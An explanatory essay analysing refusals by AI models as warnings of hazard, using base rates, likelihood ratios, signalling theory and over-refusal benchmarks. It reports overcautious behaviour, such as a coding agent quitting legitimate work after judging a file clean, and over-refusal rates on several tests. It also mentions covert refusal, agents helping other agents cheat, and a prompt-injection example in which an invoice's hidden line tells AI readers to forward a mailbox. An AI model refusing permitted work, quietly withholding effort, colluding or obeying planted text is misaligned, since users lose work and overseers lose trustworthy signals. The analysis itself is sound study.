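# How informative AI refusals are as warnings of hazard

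## What an AI refusal is and how to measure what it tells

An AI model refuses when it openly declines, in words or actions, to do all or part of what someone has asked. Companies deliberately train large language models (programs that write text, and increasingly operate other software, in response to written instructions) to refuse, so that the models will not help with weapons, fraud or abuse. The people who run the models can therefore treat a refusal as a sign that something may be dangerous. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model refuses when danger is present, how often it refuses when there is none, and how common danger is.

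*Regression*, a complaint on the programmers' forum Hacker News, describes an ordinary refusal. Its writer was generating code for an employer with Claude Managed Agents, a service from the AI company Anthropic in which the model Claude works through multi-step tasks on its own. Every time Claude read a file, the service added an instruction to check that file for malware. Claude checked and concluded that the file was not malware, but then took the same instruction as a ban on writing or extending any code, and quit. The employer paid for each session that ended this way.

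When a session stops like this, the operator has to decide what to do. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the model in a product or workflow, and is usually not the developer, the organisation that trained it. It makes sense to isolate and inspect the code repository if something in it is wrong, but to restart the job and perhaps complain to the vendor if the model is mistaken. Here the log was enough to tell which, because the agent had cleared the file before it stopped. Many refusals come with much less evidence.

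### Refusals, withdrawals, covert refusals and provider blocks

The coding agent had already begun its task when it stopped, so this was a withdrawal, in which the model abandons a task or conversation partway through. The distinction matters to an operator because a withdrawal can leave work half-finished, and because the model has by then seen more than the opening request. It may have stopped because of something in a file it opened ten steps in.

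A model may say it refuses and then supply the answer, or say it will answer and then withhold it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, therefore classified responses by what they delivered. They put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which produced 3,200 responses. The models withheld the requested output in 77% of cases, delivered a recognisable part of it in 4%, and delivered all of it in 17%. Nine in ten of the responses that withheld the output contained an explicit refusal, and in the rest the reader had to infer it.

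Li and colleagues also note that a model can silently reinterpret a request as a harmless one and answer that. This is close to covert refusal, in which a model holds back effort or leaves work undone without saying so. A covert refusal gives the operator no warning, because even if the model reacted to a real hazard, someone reading its output can't tell that it noticed anything.

In the last 2% of Li and colleagues' cases, the model never replied, because a safety filter had stopped the request. This is a provider block, a stop imposed by separate software belonging to the company that serves the model. Industry terms blur the distinction between these blocks and the model's own refusals. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes text that a filter cuts off, input that fails a validation check, and refusals by the model itself. Only the filter's intervention carries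 the machine-readable flag "refusal", while the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. An operator who counts the flags is therefore counting provider blocks, and one who watches only for software errors will miss them, because they arrive as successful responses.

Blocks also differ in what they are evidence of. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the policy areas that can trigger one, including offensive cybersecurity, dangerous biology, a residual group of other harms, work that could help to build competing AI models, and attempts to make a model print its internal reasoning. Blocks in the last two areas protect Anthropic's commercial position, so an operator has little reason to look for danger after one. Anthropic concedes that benign work can trigger the filter in most of the areas, and some blocks come with no area specified. A passage in somebody else's document can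 also trigger a block, because the filters read everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers teach refusal late in training, mostly by two methods. In instruction fine-tuning, they train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, including some refusals, so that its output becomes more like the examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare responses to the same instruction, and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. If raters tend to prefer a polite refusal to an answer that makes them uneasy, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests.

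*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) observes that the training datasets remain largely proprietary, and that annotators in one early project had no clear taxonomy of unsafe requests. They chose the more helpful and less harmful response at each turn, and so defined harm implicitly by their choices. A model trained this way generalises from many small judgements that nobody wrote down as a rule, and it can refuse a harmless request that looks like the refused ones.

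In the same paper, von Recum and colleagues define a function that predicts whether a refusal ought to occur, using only the developer's standing instructions and the messages the model has received. They note that models learn this function implicitly in training. A refusal can therefore convey something about the world only if that text reflects it. An agent about to delete a live customer database cannot react to the database being live unless something in the text shows that it is.

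Many refusals have nothing to do with danger. von Recum and colleagues distinguish "should not" refusals, made on grounds such as law or privacy, from "cannot" refusals, where the model lacks a skill, a tool or information, or the question makes no sense. A "cannot" refusal may be useful to the user, but it gives no warning of hazard. The "should not" refusals also include cases where the standing instructions forbid the task. The coding agent's refusal belongs in this category, according to the agent's own reading of the malware reminder, and such a refusal is mainly evidence about the instructions.

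Operators can sometimes sort refusals by the reason the model gives. In the sample of Li and colleagues, 70% of refusals appealed to ethics, harm or law, 6% to the model's rules and 1% to inability, while 23% gave no reason. Refusals without a reason came disproportionately from older models; GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals. But a stated reason can be wrong even when the refusal is right. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that models could answer from a source passage and altered the question or the passage in controlled ways, such as inserting a contradiction or removing a needed fact. They then asked more than 30 models either to answer or to refuse with a code naming the defect. On the single-passage version of the test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it named the right defect only 54.1% of the time.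 Detecting a defect and identifying it turned out to be separate skills. A stated reason can therefore help an operator start investigating a refusal, but it does not reliably identify the cause.

### Four hazards that a refusal might indicate

The word "danger" has so far covered several states of affairs that call for quite different responses.

The most familiar hazard behind a refusal is a harmful request, in which the user wants help with something that would injure others. The hazard then lies in the user's purpose or in the content itself. A refusal may also point to hostile input, which is text that an outsider has planted in a web page, e-mail or file to redirect the model. In that case the user is innocent and may be the intended victim. A situation can also be unsafe without anyone being malicious. For example, an agent looking for a configuration file may find a password that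 would let it use a single command to enter a system it has no permission to access. Finally, the model or its training may be faulty, in which case the refusal is a symptom of that fault.

The same refusal can be a true alarm about one thing and a false alarm about another. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to summarise a supplier's invoice, and the invoice contains a line in white type telling any AI reader to forward the accountant's mailbox. The model declines, saying it cannot help disclose private correspondence. The refusal is a false alarm about the accountant but a true alarm about the file, although the model misdescribed what it found. If a reviewer looks only at the request, sees that it was harmless and records a false refusal, the supplier's file stays in circulation.

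The coding agent's withdrawal is the opposite case. The request was legitimate, the agent itself judged the file clean, and nothing in the post suggests that the agent was near a system it should not touch, so on those counts the alarm was false. It did indicate a fault in how the model handled an instruction that the service kept inserting, and the post's title implies that the fault had gone away once and come back. But if every needless refusal counts as evidence of a fault in the model, every false alarm can be reclassified as a true one. The category is useful only where the fault is something specific that the operator or developer could act on.

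A reliability figure for refusals means little unless it is tied to a specific hazard. A model might refuse nearly all openly harmful requests yet fail to stop at most planted instructions, and the two hazards will not be equally common in any one workplace.

### From a refusal to a probability of hazard

Once the hazard is defined, three quantities matter. The hit rate is the share of hazardous cases that the model refuses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it refuses. The base rate is the share of all cases that are hazardous. The operator wants to know a fourth quantity, the predictive value, which is the share of refused cases that are hazardous.

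People often take the hit rate for the predictive value, and the two can lie very far apart. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. Among all cases, the share that are hazardous and refused equals the base rate times the hit rate. The share that are harmless and refused equals the remainder times the false-alarm rate. Dividing one by the other gives:

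odds of hazard after a refusal = odds of hazard before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a refusal multiplies the odds. At a ratio of 1, the model refuses hazardous and harmless cases at the same rate, so its refusals carry no information about the hazard, however many there are.

If a model has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, each refusal multiplies the odds of a hazard by 19. These rates are invented to represent a model that most people would call accurate. The table shows results for 100,000 requests in three workplaces that differ only in how common the hazard is.

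| Base rate | Hazardous cases refused | Harmless cases refused | Predictive value of a refusal | Chance of hazard when the model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,000 | 4,000 | 83% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 0.005% |

The model is the same in every row, but the share of refusals that are genuine falls from five in six in the first workplace to about one in fifty in the last. This is because the lower rows have so many harmless cases (third column) that the 5% the model refuses far outnumber the few real hazards.

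*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. In its example, a small computer installation logs a million records a day, and two break-in attempts affect ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also showed that raising the detector's hit rate barely helps when intrusions are this rare, because the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. The same holds for refusals wherever the hazard is rare. Raising the hit rate in the table from 95% to 100% would lift the predictive value in the bottom row from 1.9% to just under 2%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would lift it to 16%.

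A likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so it cannot be calculated from a test that uses only harmful prompts. The 77% that Li and colleagues report is in effect only a hit rate. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested both biological sequences that stood in for toxins and benign controls. Its purpose-built classifier, which is not a language model that refuses, caught 72% of the toxin stand-ins (with a wide margin of error, from 43% to 89%) at a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 65. The language models tested did not screen such sequences reliably, and whether a model engaged with a sequence at all depended heavily on the sequence's class. A rate calculated only from the cases that a model agreed to judge would therefore be misleading.

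The calculation can go wrong in practice, partly because the false-alarm rate depends on both the model and the harmless work it receives. A security firm whose staff write about exploits will see more false refusals than a bakery using the same model, so a published rate may be far off for either.

The rate of needless stops also depends on whether it is counted per step or per session. If an agent has a 5% chance of stopping needlessly at each file it reads, and the chances are independent, then 64% of harmless sessions with twenty reads will contain at least one needless stop. An agent can meet the same trigger many times in one job, as in the Hacker News case, where a reminder was attached to every read.

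A second refusal from the same model does not justify multiplying the odds by 19 again, because the two refusals are not independent given the presence or absence of a hazard. Anthropic tells programmers that re-sending a blocked request to the same model usually produces another refusal. The advice concerns provider blocks, but a model's own refusals are likely to repeat too, since in both cases whatever in the text set off the first refusal is still there. A different model's reaction is better evidence, though two models trained on similar examples may share their mistakes.

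### What it tells when the model does not refuse

An operator who relies on refusals as warnings is also relying on their absence. The corresponding formula is:

odds of hazard after no refusal = odds of hazard before × (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

With the figures used in the table, the factor is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, so silence divides the odds by 19. Silence is this reassuring nearly entirely because the hit rate is high. If the model refused in only 30% of hazardous cases, with the false-alarm rate still at 5%, a refusal would still be quite informative, since it would multiply the odds by six and raise a 20% chance of hazard to 60%. But silence would multiply the odds by 0.74, lowering the same 20% only to about 16%, so the operator would learn almost nothing from work going ahead without a refusal.

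Hit rates vary between kinds of hazard, so the absence of a refusal is stronger evidence that a request is harmless for some kinds than for others. Li and colleagues found that their models withheld the requested output for 95% of prompts about violent crime but only 47% of prompts for specialised advice on matters such as medicine and law. If we assume a false-alarm rate of 5% for both, the absence of a refusal divides the odds that a request is harmful by 19 for violent crime and by less than two for specialised advice.

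A very cautious model shows the opposite pattern, in which an answer is more informative than a refusal. In an experiment by Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered and answered only 4.3% of those it should have refused. A refusal in that experiment indicates a defect in the question or its source text, which is seldom dangerous, but the arithmetic is the same. Each refusal multiplies the odds of a defect by less than 1.6, while each answer divides them by about nine.

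Axelsson points out that when hazards are very rare, a hazard almost never follows the absence of an alarm, however good or bad the detector is. In the bottom row of the table, the chance of hazard is 0.005% when the model does not refuse. But it was only 0.1% before the model read the request, so most of the reassurance comes from the rarity of hazards. At that rate, a vendor whose model refuses nothing can truthfully advertise that 99.9% of the requests the model accepts are harmless.

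Covert refusals, in which a model reacts to a hazard by quietly doing less, count as misses. The operator sees no refusal, so each case lowers the hit rate just as if the model had overlooked the hazard.

### Why more caution raises both rates

Developers can adjust how readily a model refuses, but that alone cannot raise the hit rate without also raising the false-alarm rate. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains this trade-off in diagnosis, using eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. On its made-up scale, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor has to pick a threshold above which to treat the eye as diseased. Lowering it catches more diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones. Only better evidence, with less overlap between the groups, improves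 one rate without worsening the other.

Some harmless requests look more dangerous than some harmful ones, and training changes how dangerous a request must look before a language model refuses it.

Swets and colleagues give example figures for breast cancer screening. With a stricter threshold for raising an alarm, radiologists detect 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. With a more cautious threshold, they detect 95% and wrongly flag 50%. The extra caution lowers the likelihood ratio of an alarm from 4 to 1.9. It also makes the absence of an alarm more reassuring, since the odds of cancer then fall to a tenth of their value before screening instead of a quarter. If a refusal is treated as an alarm, then training a model to be more cautious tends to make each refusal weaker evidence of hazard and each acceptance more trustworthy.

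Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does. In the screening example, the cautious threshold gains 15 detections per 100 hazardous cases and adds 30 false alarms per 100 harmless ones. It is therefore worthwhile only if a miss does more than 2 × (harmless cases ÷ hazardous cases) times as much harm as a needless stop. At a base rate of 20%, a miss has to be more than 8 times as harmful, and at 1%, more than 198 times. The extra caution would be hard to justify for an agent that formats spreadsheets, but it might be justified for one that could release a pathogen design.

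The same reasoning applies to an operator deciding how to respond to a refusal. Stopping the work is worthwhile when the odds of hazard exceed the harm of a needless stop divided by the harm of a miss. Even at the 16% predictive value in the middle row of the table, an operator should heed every refusal if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a needless stop. Operators can also respond without halting the work, and Swets and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds when several responses are available. Reading the agent's log takes a few minutes and makes sense at quite low odds, while shutting down a production system requires much higher odds.

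A developer trains one level of caution into a model for all its users, which is a difficulty because users differ in how often they make harmful requests and in how serious the consequences of a mistake are. Providers can more easily adjust their separate filters. Anthropic, for example, has a verification programme that lets organisations doing defensive security work apply for access with fewer cyber restrictions. Checking applicants lowers the base rate of harmful requests, so the threshold of evidence for blocking their work should be higher.

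## Signalling theory: whether a refusal must be costly to be credible

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate describe a model as if it were an instrument with no stake in its readings, like the gauge that measures eye pressure. People who raise alarms often do have a stake, such as avoiding work or blame, and their listeners allow for this, partly by considering what they gave up to raise the alarm. People take an engineer who resigns over a faulty valve more seriously than one who only complains about it, because few engineers would give up a salary over a valve they believed to be sound.

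From the 1970s onwards, economists and biologists developed this intuition into signalling theory. A costly signal requires senders to give something up, which makes it worth sending only for those who are in the state they claim to be in. Cheap talk is a message that requires no such sacrifice and that the receiver cannot check directly. If the theory carried over to AI, an operator would have reason to trust a refusal more when the model gave something up to make it. But the founding papers are about job applicants, birds and deer, so applying them to AI models is an analogy, and parts of it fail.

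### Signals that only some senders can afford

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) presents the economic version. An employer can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive applicants y, in money and effort, and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required level of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

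Reaching the required education level, y*, raises any applicant's wage by 1. It takes effort worth y* to a less productive applicant and y*/2 to a more productive one. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants gain by reaching it, so the requirement sorts applicants perfectly even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. Raising the level from 1.1 to 1.9 takes more effort without improving the sorting.

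In Spence's model, education can signal productivity only if it costs productive applicants less, since otherwise both groups face the same choice and make it in the same way. Even then, if education came only in blocks of one unit or three, both groups would take the small block and neither would take the large one, so employers could not tell them apart. Spence also found stable outcomes in which every applicant acquires the same education because employers expect it, and employers learn nothing from the qualification.

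*Mate Selection* (Zahavi, 1975) proposed a similar mechanism for animals. A long, bright tail makes a peacock easier for predators to see and catch, so a male that has survived with one has passed a test that a weaker male would probably have failed. Zahavi called such features handicaps and argued that they prevent bluffing. He offered the idea as a suggestion and said his examples did not prove it.

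Grafen (1990) later supplied the mathematics in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*. In his model, males differ in a quality that females cannot observe, so females estimate it from how much each male advertises. A pair of rules, one for each sex, is stable if no individual could gain by departing from them. Grafen proved that in any stable pair where better males advertise more, advertising is honest and costly, and it costs worse males more relative to what they gain from a higher estimate. The same equations could describe a stag roaring at a rival, if roaring uses energy that a weak stag can less easily spare. Grafen stressed that the model made this explanation coherent, but that only fieldwork could show whether it was true of deer.

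### A small game with a refusing model

Grafen's condition depends on cost relative to gain, so a signal that costs every sender the same can still work, provided some senders gain more from it than others. A simple game shows how this might apply to refusals.

Suppose that a model can continue a task or refuse, and that the operator stops the work whenever it refuses. The trade-offs that training has built into the model's behaviour give stopping a value of 10 if the hazard is real and 2 if it is not. The 2 might come from raters who slightly preferred refusals whatever the facts. Refusing has the same cost in both cases, and the model refuses whenever the value of stopping is greater than that cost.

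| Cost of refusing | If the hazard is real | If there is no hazard | What the operator learns from the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses (net gain 10) | Refuses (net gain 2) | Nothing |
| 5 | Refuses (net gain 5) | Continues | Whether the hazard is real |
| 12 | Continues | Continues | Nothing |

Any cost between 2 and 10 separates the two cases, and as with Spence's required level, a cost just above 2 works as well as one just below 10. At a cost of 12, the model carries on even when the hazard is present, so the operator loses the warning.

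The table assumes that the model knows whether the hazard is real. Usually it can only estimate. If it assigns the hazard a probability p, the expected value of stopping is 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, and it refuses when:

p > (cost − 2) ÷ 8

When refusing has a cost of 6, the model refuses if it estimates the probability of a hazard at above 50%. When the cost is 9.2, it refuses only above 90%. A higher cost therefore acts like a stricter alarm threshold, and prevents some refusals when the hazard is real as well as false alarms.

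### When a free refusal is still worth believing

A message can be informative even if it costs nothing to send. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm that must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job or an easy one, when only Sally knows her ability. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally overwhelmed in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can ask her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from it. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

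A costless refusal in the small game fails this test because the model gains 2 from stopping harmless work. If the model instead loses 2 by stopping harmless work, it refuses exactly when the hazard is real, and does so at no cost. Whether a refusal must be costly to be credible therefore depends on whether training has left the model with something to gain from stopping harmless work.

Some communication is possible even when the sender's and receiver's interests partly conflict. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. They showed that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the quantity falls in, and that reports can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected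 part of the proof but confirmed the theorem that such reporting can be stable.

Suppose, for example, that danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The operator's payoff is highest when the reaction equals the danger, and the model's is highest when the reaction is 0.1 stronger. Exact reports would not last, because the model would gain by adding 0.1, the operator would learn to subtract it, and the model would then gain by adding more. A report of "low" or "high" does last if the dividing line is at 0.3. The operator then reacts at 0.15 to "low" and at 0.65 to "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the model's payoff is highest at a reaction of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the model gains nothing by reporting a danger below 0.3 as "high". If the gap between the operator's best reaction and the model's rose from 0.1 to 0.25, even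 this two-way report would stop being informative.

A refusal is a binary signal, because the model either does the work or declines. An over-cautious model's refusals can therefore be informative even though their causes range from a mild irregularity to a grave danger.

Farrell and Rabin point out that a listener can always rationally ignore cheap talk, because a speaker whom nobody heeds has no reason to be informative, and uninformative talk isn't worth heeding. They doubt that people who share a language behave like this, and think listeners instead start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. The speaker's motive can rule out belief, as in an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes where no informative outcome exists because the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action. A model whose training rewarded it for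 stopping work regardless of hazard would be such a sender.

A cost can also keep a signal honest even if honest senders never incur it. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) constructed a version of Grafen's game in which signals stay honest at no cost, even though the interests of sender and receiver conflict. For example, train passengers are fined for pulling the emergency handle for fun, but not for pulling it in a real emergency. Lachmann and colleagues therefore recommend testing the theory by examining the cost of departing from honest signalling, rather than the cost that honest signallers incur.

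Such a fine changes the small game considerably. Suppose that refusing is free, but the model loses an amount f whenever a refusal turns out to be false. The expected gain from refusing is now 2 + 8p − f(1 − p), so the model refuses when:

p > (f − 2) ÷ (f + 8)

With a flat penalty of 12 on every refusal, the model never refuses. When the penalty applies only to false refusals, the model refuses whenever it thinks the hazard is more likely than not. This works only if someone later finds out whether the hazard was real. If the operator investigates only one refusal in four, the penalty must be 48 to have the same effect.

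### What an AI model could lose by refusing

A flat cost or a fine works only if the model bears it in a way that affects its behaviour. An engineer who resigns loses a salary, but it is hard to find an equivalent loss for a model.

A model in ordinary use generally loses no reward by refusing, because it receives none. Reward is the numerical score that developers use in training to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others.

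An agent that refuses to continue after forty steps abandons its work, but this is a signalling cost only if training has disposed the agent to finish tasks. An operator could test for that disposition by planting the same instruction early in some runs and late in others, and doing the same with a harmless passage that looks similar. If the agent continues past the harmless passage more often when it has more work to lose, but still stops for the instruction, the prospect of losing work is deterring refusals on weak grounds. If the amount of work at stake affects neither response, the lost work is not acting as a signalling cost, even if it seems wasteful to the person who wanted the task done.

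The most visible cost of a refusal falls on the operator, who receives the signal. A cost that falls only on the receiver gives the sender no reason to be selective, so the employer's bill for the sessions that the coding agent abandoned did not make the agent's refusals more credible. Grafen analysed a variant in which advertising also made a male less valuable to the female who chose him. The signal stayed reliable, though males advertised less than before, but advertising in that variant still harmed the males themselves.

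The timing of a cost also matters. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a threat credible. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which uses up resources whether or not a war follows. Or it can tie its hands, for example by making the threat in public, so that it loses something only if it later backs down. An agent that discards hours of work when it refuses has at best sunk a cost. To tie its hands, it would have to lose something by reversing its refusal, and a chat model that declines a request and then complies when the user rewords it usually loses nothing.

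It is also doubtful whether a trained habit of refusing is a choice, but signalling theory does not require a conscious one. Spence remarks that applicants who acquire an education need not think of themselves as signalling. Grafen treats consciousness as irrelevant and counts a signal as voluntary if natural selection could have produced a different rule linking quality to advertising. A refusal can be a signal by that standard, because different training would have produced a different rule. Grafen adds that an animal cannot signal a quality on which its behaviour does not depend. Likewise, a model's refusals cannot signal a hazard that leaves no trace in the text it receives.

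Spence, however, reserves the word "signal" for characteristics that the individual can alter and calls fixed ones "indices". A deployed model cannot revise its own training, so from its side the refusal habit looks more like an index. Indices can still shift an employer's beliefs, but the employer learns what they indicate from past cases, not from reasoning about the applicant's incentives. The developer can alter the habit, and may lose customers by shipping a cautious model. From the developer's willingness to risk that loss, an operator might learn something about its priorities, but little about the particular file that the model has just declined to process.

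### A penalty in training is a different thing

Developers can penalise false refusals during training by giving the model a lower score each time it refuses a harmless request, which makes similar refusals less likely. This penalty no longer applies after training, so refusals in deployment may carry no penalty and still be more accurate than they were before it was introduced.

Signalling isn't needed to explain that improvement. If a technician recalibrates a smoke alarm so that toast no longer sets it off, the alarm becomes more trustworthy because it goes off less often when there is no fire, even though it faces no penalty for false alarms. Similarly, an operator who wants to know whether a training penalty worked has to measure the finished model's hit rate and false-alarm rate, because the operator can't infer either one from the size of the penalty.

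If the developer penalises every refusal equally, the model tends to refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often. If the developer instead penalises refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, the model learns to use whatever features of the text distinguish the two. This can improve one refusal rate without worsening the other, to the extent that the text contains such features and the labels are right. If the scores come from a grader that favours covert refusal, as one did in simulated research work, training will make open warnings rarer.

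Animal signalling differs from training because the penalties continue, even though natural selection also shapes signals through past penalties. Every generation of peacocks carries its tails past predators, and males that overstate their quality still suffer for it. The penalty on a trained model ended before the operator first used the model, and the penalty's effect may not extend to kinds of work that the training examples left out.

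### Claude's option to end a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat applications. It presented the feature mainly as a precaution for the models' welfare, while saying that it was highly uncertain whether they have any moral status. Claude was to end a conversation only if the user asked it to, or as a last resort after repeated attempts to redirect a persistently harmful or abusive exchange had failed. Anthropic said that in tests before release, Claude had shown a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and had tended to end such conversations when it could.

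This withdrawal has little evident cost. The user can no longer write in the closed conversation, but can start a new one at once or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Claude abandons no valuable work, because it may leave only after the exchange has stopped being productive. If Claude has something like a preference for leaving such conversations, leaving benefits it, and the act resembles Sally's claim to deserve the better-paid job.

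Yet the ending of a conversation may still be good evidence that the user was abusive or kept asking for something harmful. If Claude follows its instructions, it will end few ordinary conversations, so the false-alarm rate should be low. A reader of the transcript can also see the earlier requests and the attempts at redirection. The low false-alarm rate and the transcript would both support this inference even if ending the conversation had no cost.

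The same instructions make it hard to interpret a conversation that Claude has not ended. Anthropic directed Claude not to end a conversation when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Claude is therefore supposed to continue some of the most dangerous conversations, and an operator who took an open conversation as a sign of safety would misjudge them.

### Conviction, accuracy and reasons that an operator can check

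The most serious problem with treating costly signals as credible is that they show how strongly the sender is motivated, and a strongly motivated sender can be mistaken. Hunger strikers prove their conviction, but people have starved themselves for causes that contradict each other, so they can't all have been right.

The original theory largely avoids this difficulty because its signals are about the sender. Spence's applicant signals their own productivity, and the peacock's tail reflects the peacock's own condition. A warning about a file or a user concerns the outside world, where the sender may have no special knowledge. Lachmann's *The evolution of functionally referential meaning in a structured world* (2007; abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography) makes a similar distinction in animal calls between motivational information, which concerns the caller's intentions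 or emotional state, and referential information, which concerns external objects. Most calls seem to carry mainly motivational information.

In the small game, a cost can do little to prevent honest errors. Suppose a model sees the word "exploit" in a harmless security report and assigns a 95% probability to a hazard. Stopping is then worth 9.6 to the model, so it will refuse at any cost below that. A cost high enough to prevent this false refusal would also suppress every true warning made with less than 95% confidence. An operator who sees the model refuse at a cost of 9 learns that its estimate was above 87.5%, but still has to find out whether such estimates tend to be right.

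Sacrifice can also serve purposes other than warning. Cronk notes in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena* that some honest signals are not costly and that some costs signallers bear do not help ensure honesty. AI agents have given up their own runs to help other agents cheat, so an abandoned run does not by itself indicate a hazard that the agent wanted to avoid.

The operator can often check the reason for a refusal instead of judging the agent's motive. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into studies of cheap talk and studies of verifiable information. In the second group, which began with papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, senders can withhold what they know but cannot lie about it. A refusal that quotes evidence is close to this second kind. If the accountant's agent quotes the line hidden in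 the supplier's invoice, the accountant can open the file and check. If the line is there, the warning is sound even if the agent gained by stopping and lost nothing.

Checking a quotation takes a minute or two. If the quoted line is missing, the stated reason was wrong and the refusal is much weaker evidence of a hazard. It is still some evidence, because models can detect a problem and misidentify it.

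When information can be verified, withholding it can be informative too. A buyer reasonably suspects a used car when the seller could show an inspection report and does not. Similarly, if a model is able to quote suspicious text but refuses without giving a reason, it probably found no such text. This inference is reliable only to the extent that the model usually presents evidence when it has some. Operators can make this more likely by instructing agents to quote the text and name the file whenever they stop, which also makes it easier to recognise a refusal with no evidence behind it.

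Checkable reasons are most useful when a model refuses because of planted instructions or an unsafe situation, since a person can inspect the evidence in a file or log. They help less with harmful requests, because no document records the user's purpose and a full explanation can itself be hazardous. For example, a model that names the dangerous step in a laboratory protocol discloses part of what it was withholding. The operator may then have only the request to examine, and has to rely on how often the model has been right about similar requests.

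## Tests with labelled requests: how often refusals are false alarms

To measure how often a model has been right about similar requests, researchers can write a group of harmful requests and a group of harmless ones, give them all to the model, and count the refusals in each group. The share of requests refused is the hit rate for the harmful group and the false-alarm rate for the harmless group.

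The harmful and harmless requests in a test have to look alike. If the harmful ones were about nerve gas and the harmless ones about cooking, almost any model would separate them perfectly, and an operator would learn nothing about how it handles doubtful cases. Test writers therefore look for harmless requests that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

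### How test writers find harmless requests that models refuse

Paul Röttger and colleagues published the first dedicated test of this kind, XSTest, in 2023. It has 250 hand-written harmless prompts in ten categories and 200 unsafe lookalikes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which collects results for 81 models, lists the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates current models well. In 2024 Justin Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, which has 80,000 machine-written prompts. They tested 32 models and found that the more safety-aligned ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests, as expected from the trade-off between the two rates.

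Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) considered these tests too easy and built a harder one, *FalseReject*. One model wrote requests that sounded dangerous, a second judged whether they were, and a pool of other models tried to answer them. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model in the pool refused it and a further check found it harmless. Human annotators then helped select about 1,100 requests that looked sensitive but that a model could safely answer, given enough context. Of the 29 models tested, DeepSeek-R1 complied most often, with 87.5% of the requests. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half.

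Those figures are not false-alarm rates for ordinary work, because the test excluded any request that every model in the pool answered. Zhang and colleagues also ran the same set of models on several tests. On average the models refused 6.2% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, 12.1% in XSTest and 40.5% in FalseReject. If we assume a hit rate of 95% on each test, the likelihood ratio of a refusal is about 15 on OR-Bench, 8 on XSTest and 2.3 on FalseReject, and these ratios differ only because the harmless prompts do.

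### Rewording a request, and longer conversations

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, wrote 580 safe and unsafe prompts of 12 types. In one experiment, they identified the words that had made four Llama models more likely to refuse, then had a language model reword each prompt to avoid those words while keeping its meaning. Before rewording, Llama-3.1-8B refused 31.5% of the unsafe prompts and 8.4% of the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of just under 4. Afterwards, it refused 30% and 1.3%, a ratio of 23. Llama-2-7B's ratio rose from about 10 to 27.

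The rewording removed most of the false alarms but few of the hits. An operator who rewords a refused request in neutral terms and gets a second refusal therefore has better evidence of hazard than the first refusal gave. The exact ratio is uncertain because 1.3% of the safe prompts is at most seven prompts.

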